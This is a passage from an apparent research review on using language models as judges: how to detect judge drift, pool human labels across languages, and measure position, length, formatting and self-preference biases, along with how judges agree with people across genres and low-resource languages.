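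The team can check a new version of the judge without collecting new labels, by running it on the responses that are already labelled and measuring its error rates again. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this idea to monitor a live product. The current judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items. Since the items and their labels never change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. A common alternative, repeating a significance test after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

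The fixed items have to cover every language in which the team uses the judge, since an update could change verdicts in Swahili but not in English. The team also needs a new check when it changes the judge's prompt. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes from a multilingual study that teams must validate both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before deployment.

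### Can pooling across languages save labels?

Labeling each language separately is expensive. If a team needs 200 labels per language, it needs 4,000 for twenty languages. The possible savings from pooling labels across languages depend on whether the team wants one overall score or a score for each language.

For an overall score, the team can correct each language with its own labels and then average the results, weighted by each language's share of the test set. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) show in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that this kind of grouping never makes PPI++ less precise for an average, provided that samples are large and labels are divided in proportion to each group's share. Grouping helps most when the judge's bias or noise differs between groups. On a dataset of multilingual summaries, their method with 300 human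 labels was about as precise as using 600 human labels without a judge. But they grouped the summaries by the judge's score, so the result doesn't show how many labels grouping by language would save.

For separate scores, one option is partial pooling, which takes a weighted average of a language's own error rate and the average across languages. The weight on the language's own rate is

(variance between languages) / (variance between languages + sampling variance)

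Suppose specificity averages 0.80 across languages with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the judge rejects 18 of 30 incorrect responses in one language. Partial pooling gives that language's own estimate of 0.60 a weight of about 0.65, so the pooled estimate is 0.67. In the two-language example, this would give the second language a corrected score of 73%, compared with 81% using the English rates. However, partial pooling pulls the estimates for unusual languages towards the average, and a judge's errors are most likely to go unnoticed in those languages.

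*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also accepts some bias to reduce noise. It estimates the model's score and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a plausible range based on the labels. A version with separate error rates for each group (levels of judge confidence, not languages) reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, mostly when labels were scarce.

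Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, tested pooling across 72 related tasks with up to 40 labelled items each. The tasks measured whether chatbots gave different answers about the 2024 US election when they knew the user's race or party. For each task, the researchers used the other tasks to learn a curve that converts judge scores into human scores, then corrected the remaining error with the task's own labels. This gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. Averaging the corrections across tasks would have biased the estimates, because the judge's errors differed from task to task.

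The method should carry over to languages when the judge gives ratings, but it offers little over PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, with large samples, its gain comes only from a curved relationship between judge scores and human scores. Yes-or-no verdicts give only two points, which a straight line always fits.

With yes-or-no verdicts, a team can still use the PPI++ weight λ from languages with more labels for a language that has few. A poorly fitting λ widens the interval but doesn't bias the score, as long as the language's own labels come from a random sample of its test responses.

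## Which biases do judges show, and how do they vary by type of text?

A judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out over a large benchmark, but a systematic bias doesn't. For example, two models might be equally good, but only one uses bullet points. If the judge picks the bulleted answer in 10% of comparisons regardless of content and splits the rest evenly, the model with bullet points wins 55% of the time.

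To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature of an answer and keep everything else the same. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research) did this with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Its bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the version with the feature, minus the share in which it chose the other version. The score runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge scores 0.

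| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Bias towards one position was 0.04 or less for every judge, far below most of the style scores. But these five models date from 2024 and 2025, and tests of newer judges, or of the same judges on other material, have produced some different results.

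### Order of presentation

The standard test for position bias is to show the judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. Soumik used two copies of one answer, which is an easy case because the judge can detect that they are identical. On real pairs from MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one of the two positions about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 58.3% for GPT-5.4 and 69.2% for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Gemini's rate would be roughly 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties. Qwen also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be very consistent and still be biased.

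Order matters more when the answers are close. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of similar length, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1. Which position benefited depended largely on whether the prompt put the article before or after the summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek almost always favoured the first summary when the article came first, and usually favoured the second when the article came last.

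A judge choosing at random would reverse half of its verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found reversals in 55% of pairs across four older open-weight judges, and in 79% for Gemma 2. Random noise can't produce a rate as high as 79%, so Gemma 2's verdicts must have depended on position.

The same judge can also behave differently on different texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small position bias on MT-Bench's chat answers, at 54.1%. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 cases in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either position on the same data.

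Randomising the order of the answers stops position bias from favouring any particular model, but comparisons decided by position still carry no information about quality, so they pull win rates towards 50%. If a model would win 70% of comparisons on quality, but position alone decides 30% of them, its measured win rate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%.

### Length

Soumik tested for length bias by padding answers to nearly three times their original length without adding new facts. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the padded answers, Llama by a net 22 of the 50 pairs (a score of +0.44). Claude favoured the originals by a net six pairs (−0.12), which in such a small sample is weak evidence that it prefers short answers.

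The opposite test is to cut a complete answer short. When Soumik cut answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. The judges can therefore pick the longer answer when it is better, even if some of them also reward padding.

Norman and colleagues found less evidence of length bias. Across 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was never above 0.011. But Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations near zero in that study and strong length bias in Soumik's. Natural pairs differ in many ways besides length, and these differences can hide a bias that appears when answers are padded. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising their result to other prompts and tasks.

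Length bias seems to be larger for summaries. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made the models rewrite each summary until it was about a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary won 57%. Rewriting also changes the content, so this drop only approximates the effect of length.

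*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong association between length and ranking, this time in medical answers. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they often cover more and completeness was one of the five criteria.

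### Formatting and style

Soumik's style test compared markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) with plain prose that had the same content. People might find markdown easier to read, so Soumik also asked two annotators to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 73 to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. This sample is too small to establish how much formatting people in general want, but the gap between the annotators and most of the judges is large.

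Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran a harder test on newer models. They made the wrong answer in each pair more attractive and left the correct one plain or hesitant, then counted how often the judge still chose the correct answer:

| What the wrong answer had | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
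| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Made-up citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Formatting rarely made these judges accept a wrong solution to a maths problem. This doesn't contradict Soumik's result, because the answers in each of Soumik's pairs had the same content, so the judge had little besides formatting to compare. Formatting is therefore most likely to matter when judges compare models of similar quality, and those comparisons decide places on a leaderboard.

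The fabricated citations misled the judges much more often. Gemma 4 did no better than chance, and even Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong about one time in five. Some of these errors may be ordinary factual mistakes, but adding a warning about the bias to the prompt raised Opus's accuracy to 90.6%, so many of its errors evidently didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

### Preference for a model's own text

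A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is the best, so comparing its ranking with other judges' rankings of the same answer measures bias better than counting how often it picks itself. In Ansari and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall. On average, judges ranked their own model's answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. The model names were hidden from the judges, and revealing them slightly reduced the effect.

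About an eighth of the 1.22-place gap comes from the method, because when the other judges move their own answers up, they push everyone else's down. The study also compares judges only with each other, as the review by physicians is incomplete, so we can't tell whether a judge overrates its own answers or the others underrate them.

A judge's preference for related models is harder to explain as a preference for its own best work. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers from those families, but never their own answers. A family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiarity may partly explain this gap. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

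Researchers dispute how much of this is self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be a poor judge of other models' answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges were often almost as likely to choose that answer. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated, mostly with older models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference under blind judging once they controlled for quality. Labelling a choice as the judge's own still raised its score, even when the label was false.

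Self-preference can appear even when a program could check the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code would pass individual tests. When the code failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. Such errors were rare overall, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, but this was measured against a majority vote of five LLM judges.

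The size of the effect depends on the task. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each other's work as coding agents. Switching judges moved the average score by about 4% of the range, and both judges preferred GPT-5.5. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, the effect was 1.22 places for written answers but about 0.6 for conversations with a simulated patient. Differences between medical specialties were no larger than chance would produce.

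### What nine debiasing strategies achieved

Soumik also tested nine ways of prompting the judges, including the plain prompt. Some added a rubric, step-by-step reasoning or repeated votes, and some swapped the order of the answers and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The best method on MT-Bench combined the rubric, the reasoning and the swap, raising agreement with people from 58% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, as did a 7-point gain for Claude from reasoning alone. Llama's gain of 4.5 points did not, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed.

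Higher agreement didn't necessarily mean less bias. The combined prompt gave Claude its largest gain in agreement, but Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced it to 0.49. No strategy reduced length bias in every model.

Judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differed even lowered agreement on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. GPT-4o fell from 73% to 62%. A tie is always wrong on this benchmark, whereas a verdict that changes with the order is right in one of the two orders. The 11-point drop therefore suggests that order decided roughly 22% of GPT-4o's verdicts, despite its tiny position bias on identical answers. The swap exposed a weakness that already existed. A team that must choose a winner can send the pairs with conflicting verdicts to a person instead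 of recording a tie.

### How agreement varies by genre

All of these tests measure how a judge reacts to one feature of a text. Its overall agreement with people also depends on what kind of text it is judging. The broadest comparison is Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, who ran 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions as the human annotators. They used kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for ratings, and estimated how well one person's labels matched those of the whole group. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

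| Text being judged | Measure | GPT-4o and people | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chinese–English translation, 2020 | Correlation | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Chat about set topics | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chat in an assigned persona | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
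| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o was nearly as good as a person at checking whether a summary was consistent with its article, and it did well at judging steps of mathematical reasoning, with a correlation of 0.82. It was poor at rating chatbot conversation, and it agreed with people on safety less often than chance would predict. All the models agreed with people more closely on text written by humans than on text written by machines, which is a problem because judges mostly grade machine output.

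Results within a genre can vary as much as results between genres. On English–German translation, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.63 on the 2020 data and 0.22 on the 2023 data. Perhaps the newer translation systems were closer in quality and therefore harder to rank. Claims about how well judges evaluate translation should specify which translations they judged.

Newer judges have improved mostly on questions with a correct answer. In Norman and colleagues' tests, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench's preference labels it rose only from 0.451 to 0.457. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88 on JudgeBench and 0.49 on MT-Bench.

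In medicine, Bavaresco and colleagues found agreement close to zero for every model. That result is hard to interpret because many models gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced invalid replies with random labels. The much higher kappas in the healthcare review described earlier are probably a better guide to medical judging. For specialist work more generally, Zarei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which LLM judges agreed with experts about two thirds of the time. The evidence on law is thinner, as the low correlation between the LLM judge and lawyers in Rolshoven and colleagues' study comes only from summaries of court decisions.

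The largest gap in the evidence is on creative writing. None of Bavaresco and colleagues' 20 datasets contains fiction or poetry. The nearest evidence is on judging how engaging a text is, where all the models' ratings correlated weakly with people's. That fits the poor results on chat, but results for stories could well be different.

### Possible causes

One plausible cause is the lack of a checkable answer. A judge that can solve the problem itself doesn't have to rely on how the answer looks. This would explain why newer models have gained so much on JudgeBench, and why formatting had a large effect on judgments of Soumik's equivalent answers but a small one on judgments of Yin and colleagues' maths solutions.

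A lack of specialist knowledge must matter in some cases, but it can't explain them all. The lawyers and the LLM judge agreed least on matters such as clarity, which require little legal knowledge. The contrast between maths and biology in Fiedler's MMLU-Pro study may have more to do with how the answers were written than with the judges' knowledge of the subjects. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy, so a judge with enough medical knowledge may still favour its own way of communicating with patients.

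Disagreement between people probably explains much of the stagnation on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues' human voters agree with each other at a kappa of about 0.45, counting ties and assuming each verdict is equally common. The better judges are already at that level, so they have little room to improve.

A rubric designed for another genre could also cause trouble. A criterion such as "authoritative sources" makes sense for a written medical answer, but a doctor doesn't recite references to a patient, so Ansari and colleagues reworded their criteria for conversations. There is little direct evidence of how much damage a badly matched rubric does. When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric from the written task, the judges kept the same preference between two answers 91.5% of the time, and self-preference hardly changed. Poorly matched rubrics are unlikely to explain most of the spread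 in Bavaresco and colleagues' results, since most of the datasets came with their own instructions.

### Are these genres simply harder for people too?

Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, can't explain why GPT-4o agrees with people much less on persona chat than on news summaries or Chinese–English translation. In Bavaresco and colleagues' data, one person matched the group about equally well on all three (0.61, 0.62 and 0.62), but GPT-4o's correlations with people were 0.22, 0.59 and 0.54. Difficulty explains more of the result on conversation safety, where people agreed poorly with each other, but even there GPT-4o did much worse than a person.

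A group of annotators can agree on something that other people don't see. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with three experts' ratings and at 0.04 with five crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so they weren't answering at random. But the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Larger versions of the judge agreed more with the experts but no more with the crowdworkers.

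Measured against only the crowdworkers' labels, this judge would have seemed to fail completely at a task on which people agree. Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with judges closer to non-experts than to experts, but their experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets. Narayanan's comparison is better controlled because both groups rated the same summaries, although it covers only one dataset and one family of judges.

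The low score on persona chat could therefore reflect an unusual group of annotators as well as a weak judge. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a second group to rate the same conversations. If the new group's ratings predicted the original ones much better than the judge's score of 0.22, the judge would be missing something that people generally notice. Few public datasets allow this check, because most merge their annotators' ratings into a single score or use only one group.

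## Do judges agree with people less in low-resource languages?

Judges often agree with people less in languages with little training data, but the drop varies by task, and on some tasks it is close to zero. Studies are also hard to compare because some measure a judge's agreement with human labels in each language, while others check whether it gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages, which requires no human labels.

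### Consistency and accuracy

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 100 answers in English and then Swahili translations of the same answers. If it accepts all of them both times, it is perfectly consistent, however many of the answers are wrong. But if the two verdicts differ on 20 answers, and translation hasn't changed which answers are correct, one verdict in each of those 20 pairs must be wrong. The judge has then made at least 20 errors in 200 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 10%, though this doesn't show which language has more of the errors.

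Repeating a test in one language has the same limitation. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge marked and categorised passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. Three runs of the judge agreed with each other much more than the human annotators did. In Hausa, the overlap between runs had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Overlap with the human labels was 0.08 under the strictest scoring and 0.46 under the most lenient. Some of that gap must come from disagreement among the annotators, but the judge's consistency did not show that it marked the same passages as people.

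### GPT-4 in European, East Asian and Indian languages

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4 with more than 20,000 human judgements of machine-written documents, continuations and summaries. Three annotators rated each text on five qualities, including whether it sounded right to a native speaker and whether it followed the instructions. The table gives agreement in five of the nine languages, as weighted F1 scores:

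| Language | Annotators with each other | GPT-4 with the annotators' majority |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Chinese | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Czech | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Doğruöz and colleagues cite this study as a warning about low-resource languages, but all nine of its languages are in the top two Joshi classes. Japanese, which has the largest gap, is in the highest class, so a shortage of data can't be the only reason for weak agreement.

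The scores probably also make GPT-4 look better than it was. People rated most of the texts as good, so a judge that always gave top marks would have agreed with them most of the time. GPT-4 gave top marks in most cases, even when the annotators disagreed or gave lower scores. Hada and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the agreement comes from this tendency.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, studied ten Indian languages, several of them low-resource. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language, half of them about local culture. Between 12 and 20 models answered the questions in each language, and native speakers employed by the data company Karya made about 90,000 evaluations, three for each item. Both they and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, and also rated single answers for language, task quality and made-up content. The table shows the average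 kappas:

| Task and type of question | People with each other | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise, cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Ratings, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Ratings, cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 nearly matched people at choosing between two answers about health or finance, but it did much worse at rating answers about culture. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because the researchers compared it with the combined verdict of three people.

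On ratings, GPT-4's agreement with people was especially weak in Bengali and Odia. On pairwise comparisons, it was weakest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, while in Hindi and Kannada GPT-4 agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. Agreement doesn't closely follow the amount of text available in a language. Bengali has far more text online than Gujarati, yet Kendall's tau between the human and GPT-4 rankings of models from pairwise comparisons was 0.66 in Bengali and 0.85 in Gujarati.

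The rankings were often more reliable than the individual verdicts. In Marathi, tau was 0.82 despite the weak agreement on single comparisons, presumably because many of the errors cancelled out. In Bengali, even the ranking from ratings was poor, with a tau of 0.43.

### Newer results from African languages

The gaps persist in studies from 2026. In safety tests, *TukaBench* (2026) found average agreement between judges and people of 80% in Swahili but below 60% in Yorùbá and Igbo, which have fewer resources. Swahili was the strongest language in that study but the weakest in KC's test with damaged responses, which also covered English, Hindi and Arabic. Together, these results fit a gradual decline from well-resourced languages to Swahili and then to smaller African languages, although the two studies used different tasks and judges.

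*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers as raters of language-tutoring answers in ten African languages. GPT-5.2 generally gave lower scores than people did, and the gap was larger in Yorùbá and Zulu. The gap was smaller for coherence and naturalness than for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. The comparison used 100 samples, or about ten per language if they were spread evenly. It also relied on average scores, so a judge could rank the answers just as people did and still show a large gap.

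### The same correct answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured judges' consistency across languages instead of their agreement with people. They tested five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B) on question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. The datasets covered 25 languages in total, and each task used the same content in all of its languages. The judges decided whether each answer was correct, or graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu then calculated Fleiss' kappa, treating the verdicts in each language as a separate rater's.

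Their headline figure is an average kappa of about 0.3, but the results they publish for each model and task average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Consistency with English was generally higher for European languages and particularly poor for some low-resource ones. One judge's verdicts on mathematics answers in Telugu and in English had a kappa of 0.002.

These kappas are hard to interpret because every answer in the study was the dataset's own correct answer. A good judge should therefore accept nearly everything, and kappa is often low when one verdict dominates. Two of the published results show how misleading this can be:

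| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. For GPT-3.5, chance agreement is 0.977² + 0.023², or about 0.955, and a kappa of 0.14 adds only 0.14 × 0.045 to that. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 is the highest in the study, but its verdicts on summaries changed between languages about five times as often as GPT-3.5's verdicts on question answering. The study shows real inconsistency, since a good judge wouldn't reject a third of the correct summaries, but kappa doesn't reliably show where it is worst.

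The study also measures only sensitivity, not specificity, because it uses only correct answers. A judge that accepts every fluent-looking answer in Telugu, right or wrong, would score very well. Fu and Liu chose correct answers because wrong answers that match across languages are hard to obtain.

They also conclude that neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improves consistency. Among Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, consistency showed no steady trend with size, and on translation the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. The evidence on training is weaker. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for many languages, averaged a kappa of 0.27 on yes-or-no verdicts, the same as Qwen, a model more than twice its size, and well above Llama's 0.16. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish whether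 multilingual training helps. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the extra languages. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tried to separate the judge's behaviour from differences in the text. They had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with English for comparison. They used the same settings in every language, including the industry, the customer's problem and the number of messages. GPT-5-mini then judged 100 dialogues per model in each language. If it ranked the six models differently in different languages, they took this as a sign that its judging didn't transfer.

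Automatic measures of vocabulary and similarity of meaning supported the assumption that the dialogues were comparable. The judge's rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were also stable, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.62 between languages. Its rankings were less stable on measures that depend on a whole conversation. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judges need calibration in each language before assessing text in it.

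But the average coherence scores they publish don't support this:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The models rank in almost the same order in all three languages. Only the top two and the bottom two swap places, and tau calculated from these averages is between 0.83 and 0.87. The paper's appendix also describes coherence rankings as stable between Finnish and Hungarian, which contradicts the −0.17 in the main text. Until the authors explain these discrepancies, the claim that coherence judgements break down between related languages is unproven.

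The evidence of instability is stronger for the other measure, which required the judge to work out from each dialogue which settings had produced it. The published averages rank the models very differently across languages, with GPT-4.1-mini first in Estonian but fourth in Hungarian. However, accuracy in Finnish was only about 48 to 57% on settings with two options, such as whether the agent was junior or senior. That is close to guessing, so rankings based on these scores are bound to be unstable.

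Dialogues generated with identical settings can also differ in quality. If a model writes more coherent Finnish than Estonian, a judge should rank it differently in the two languages. Chung and Freienthal accept they can't completely rule this out. They had human labels for only 100 Estonian dialogues, so they couldn't check whether people would have ranked the models the same way in each language.

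### Where judges did well

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, give the clearest example of an apparent judge bias that the benchmark caused. They built 5,120 short factual questions and answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half of the answers were correct, and each was worded either confidently or with a hedge such as "I think". In a small pilot, the judge seemed to penalise hedged answers heavily when it graded them one at a time.

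After the researchers repaired faulty templates in the multilingual data and added quality checks, the penalty largely disappeared. The judge was right on 99.8% of items, with only about ten errors. Even if all ten were in Bengali, and Bengali made up a quarter of the items, accuracy in Bengali would still be about 99%. But Bengali was one of GPT-4's weakest languages in the Indian study, so the task evidently matters a great deal. Checking a short factual answer is much easier than rating an open-ended one.

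With the repaired data, the judge still preferred the confident answer in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs where the two answers were equally correct and differed only in style. Datta and Baitalik describe this as a preference specific to the task and the pairwise format, not a general bias against hedging.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges decided whether a model had complied with or refused a request for misinformation. Their agreement with people was also high, typically above 85%, but it was lower and more variable in Igbo.

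Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, report good agreement between judges and people, but their judges, unusually, only had to read English. Models translated English sentences into 29 other languages and back, and three small judges compared each result with the original and scored how much of the meaning survived. On 300 examples, the judges' average score had a correlation of 0.78 with the average of three professional annotators. Burkert and colleagues argue that comparing English with English makes the scores equally reliable for every language.

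### What could explain the drop?

Weak comprehension is a likely cause. Watts and colleagues looked through a few examples and found that GPT-4 was worse than people at detecting grammatical mistakes in Indian languages. It also tended to give answers higher marks for language than the annotators did, which is to be expected if it misses mistakes.

Burkert and colleagues also tested whether models can spot grammatical errors. For example, three of five models accepted a Finnish sentence that used "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of "Thaimaahan". The best model scored only 0.36 on the full test, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models missed errors more often than they invented them. The linguists deliberately chose sentences that fooled models, so the test exaggerates how often a judge would miss ordinary mistakes. It also can't show that comprehension is worse in low-resource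 languages, because each language had its own set of difficult sentences.

Hada and colleagues ran a cruder test by shuffling 10% of the words in a text. GPT-4 often lowered its score for how natural the text sounded, but it never did so for Chinese or Japanese documents. This could mean that GPT-4 was less sensitive to errors in those languages, or that their word order is more flexible, as the researchers suggest. If the shuffling relied on spaces between words, it would also have left most Chinese and Japanese text intact.

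Cultural knowledge explains part of the drop in the Indian study. On ratings, people agreed with each other almost as well about cultural answers (0.47) as about health and finance answers (0.49), while GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.37 on health and finance but only 0.24 on culture. One cultural question was why parents in Telugu tradition pay for the birth of a daughter's first child. A judge could understand every word of an answer and still not know whether it was right. But GPT-4 also agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other on health and finance, so culture can't explain the whole drop.

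Translated test items can cause a drop in agreement that has nothing to do with the judge. A study of consistency needs the same content in every language, but a bad translation can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Watts and colleagues avoided this by having native speakers write questions separately in each language. However, the questions may be harder in some languages, so the differences between languages in their results are less precise than they look.

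The language of the rubric seems to matter less. Chung and Freienthal had a native speaker translate the judge's instructions into Estonian, and the average scores changed by less than 0.05. They tested this in only one language, though, and changes in individual scores could have cancelled out in the average. Hada and colleagues and Fu and Liu wrote all their instructions in English, so their results can't show whether the language of the instructions matters.

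Unreliable human labels are a problem in some studies. The three Estonian annotators had a kappa of only 0.39 on coherence, so even a perfect judge would often have disagreed with them. But unreliable labels don't explain the results in Bengali and Odia. People agreed with each other on ratings about equally well in all ten Indian languages, while GPT-4 agreed with them less in those two.

Answer quality is harder to rule out as a cause of lower agreement. Models write worse in low-resource languages, so a judge there sees more bad answers. Annotators in the Indian study reported that answers in Odia and Tamil had so many grammatical errors that they were hard to read. When people considered both answers in a pair to contain made-up content, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. A judge with the same weakness in every language would therefore agree with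 people less wherever such pairs are more common. To separate this effect from a real loss of accuracy, researchers would need to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language.

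## Are some languages scored more generously than others?

A judge can rank responses well in every language and still give higher marks in some languages than in others. Zhou and colleagues had judges grade the same responses in 23 languages. Lower-resource languages mostly got higher scores, even though models usually perform worse in them.

### The same responses in 23 languages

The responses came from RewardBench, where each prompt has a better and a worse response, and from its multilingual version, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). Zhou and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They graded only the worse response to each prompt, because scores for the better ones tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

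Four of the eight evaluators were prompted judges. They rated each response from 1 to 5, following instructions written in the same language as the response. The other four were reward models. Zhou and colleagues standardised the reward models' scores so that they could average them. These are some of the results:

| Language | Prompted judges (1–5) | Reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
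| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
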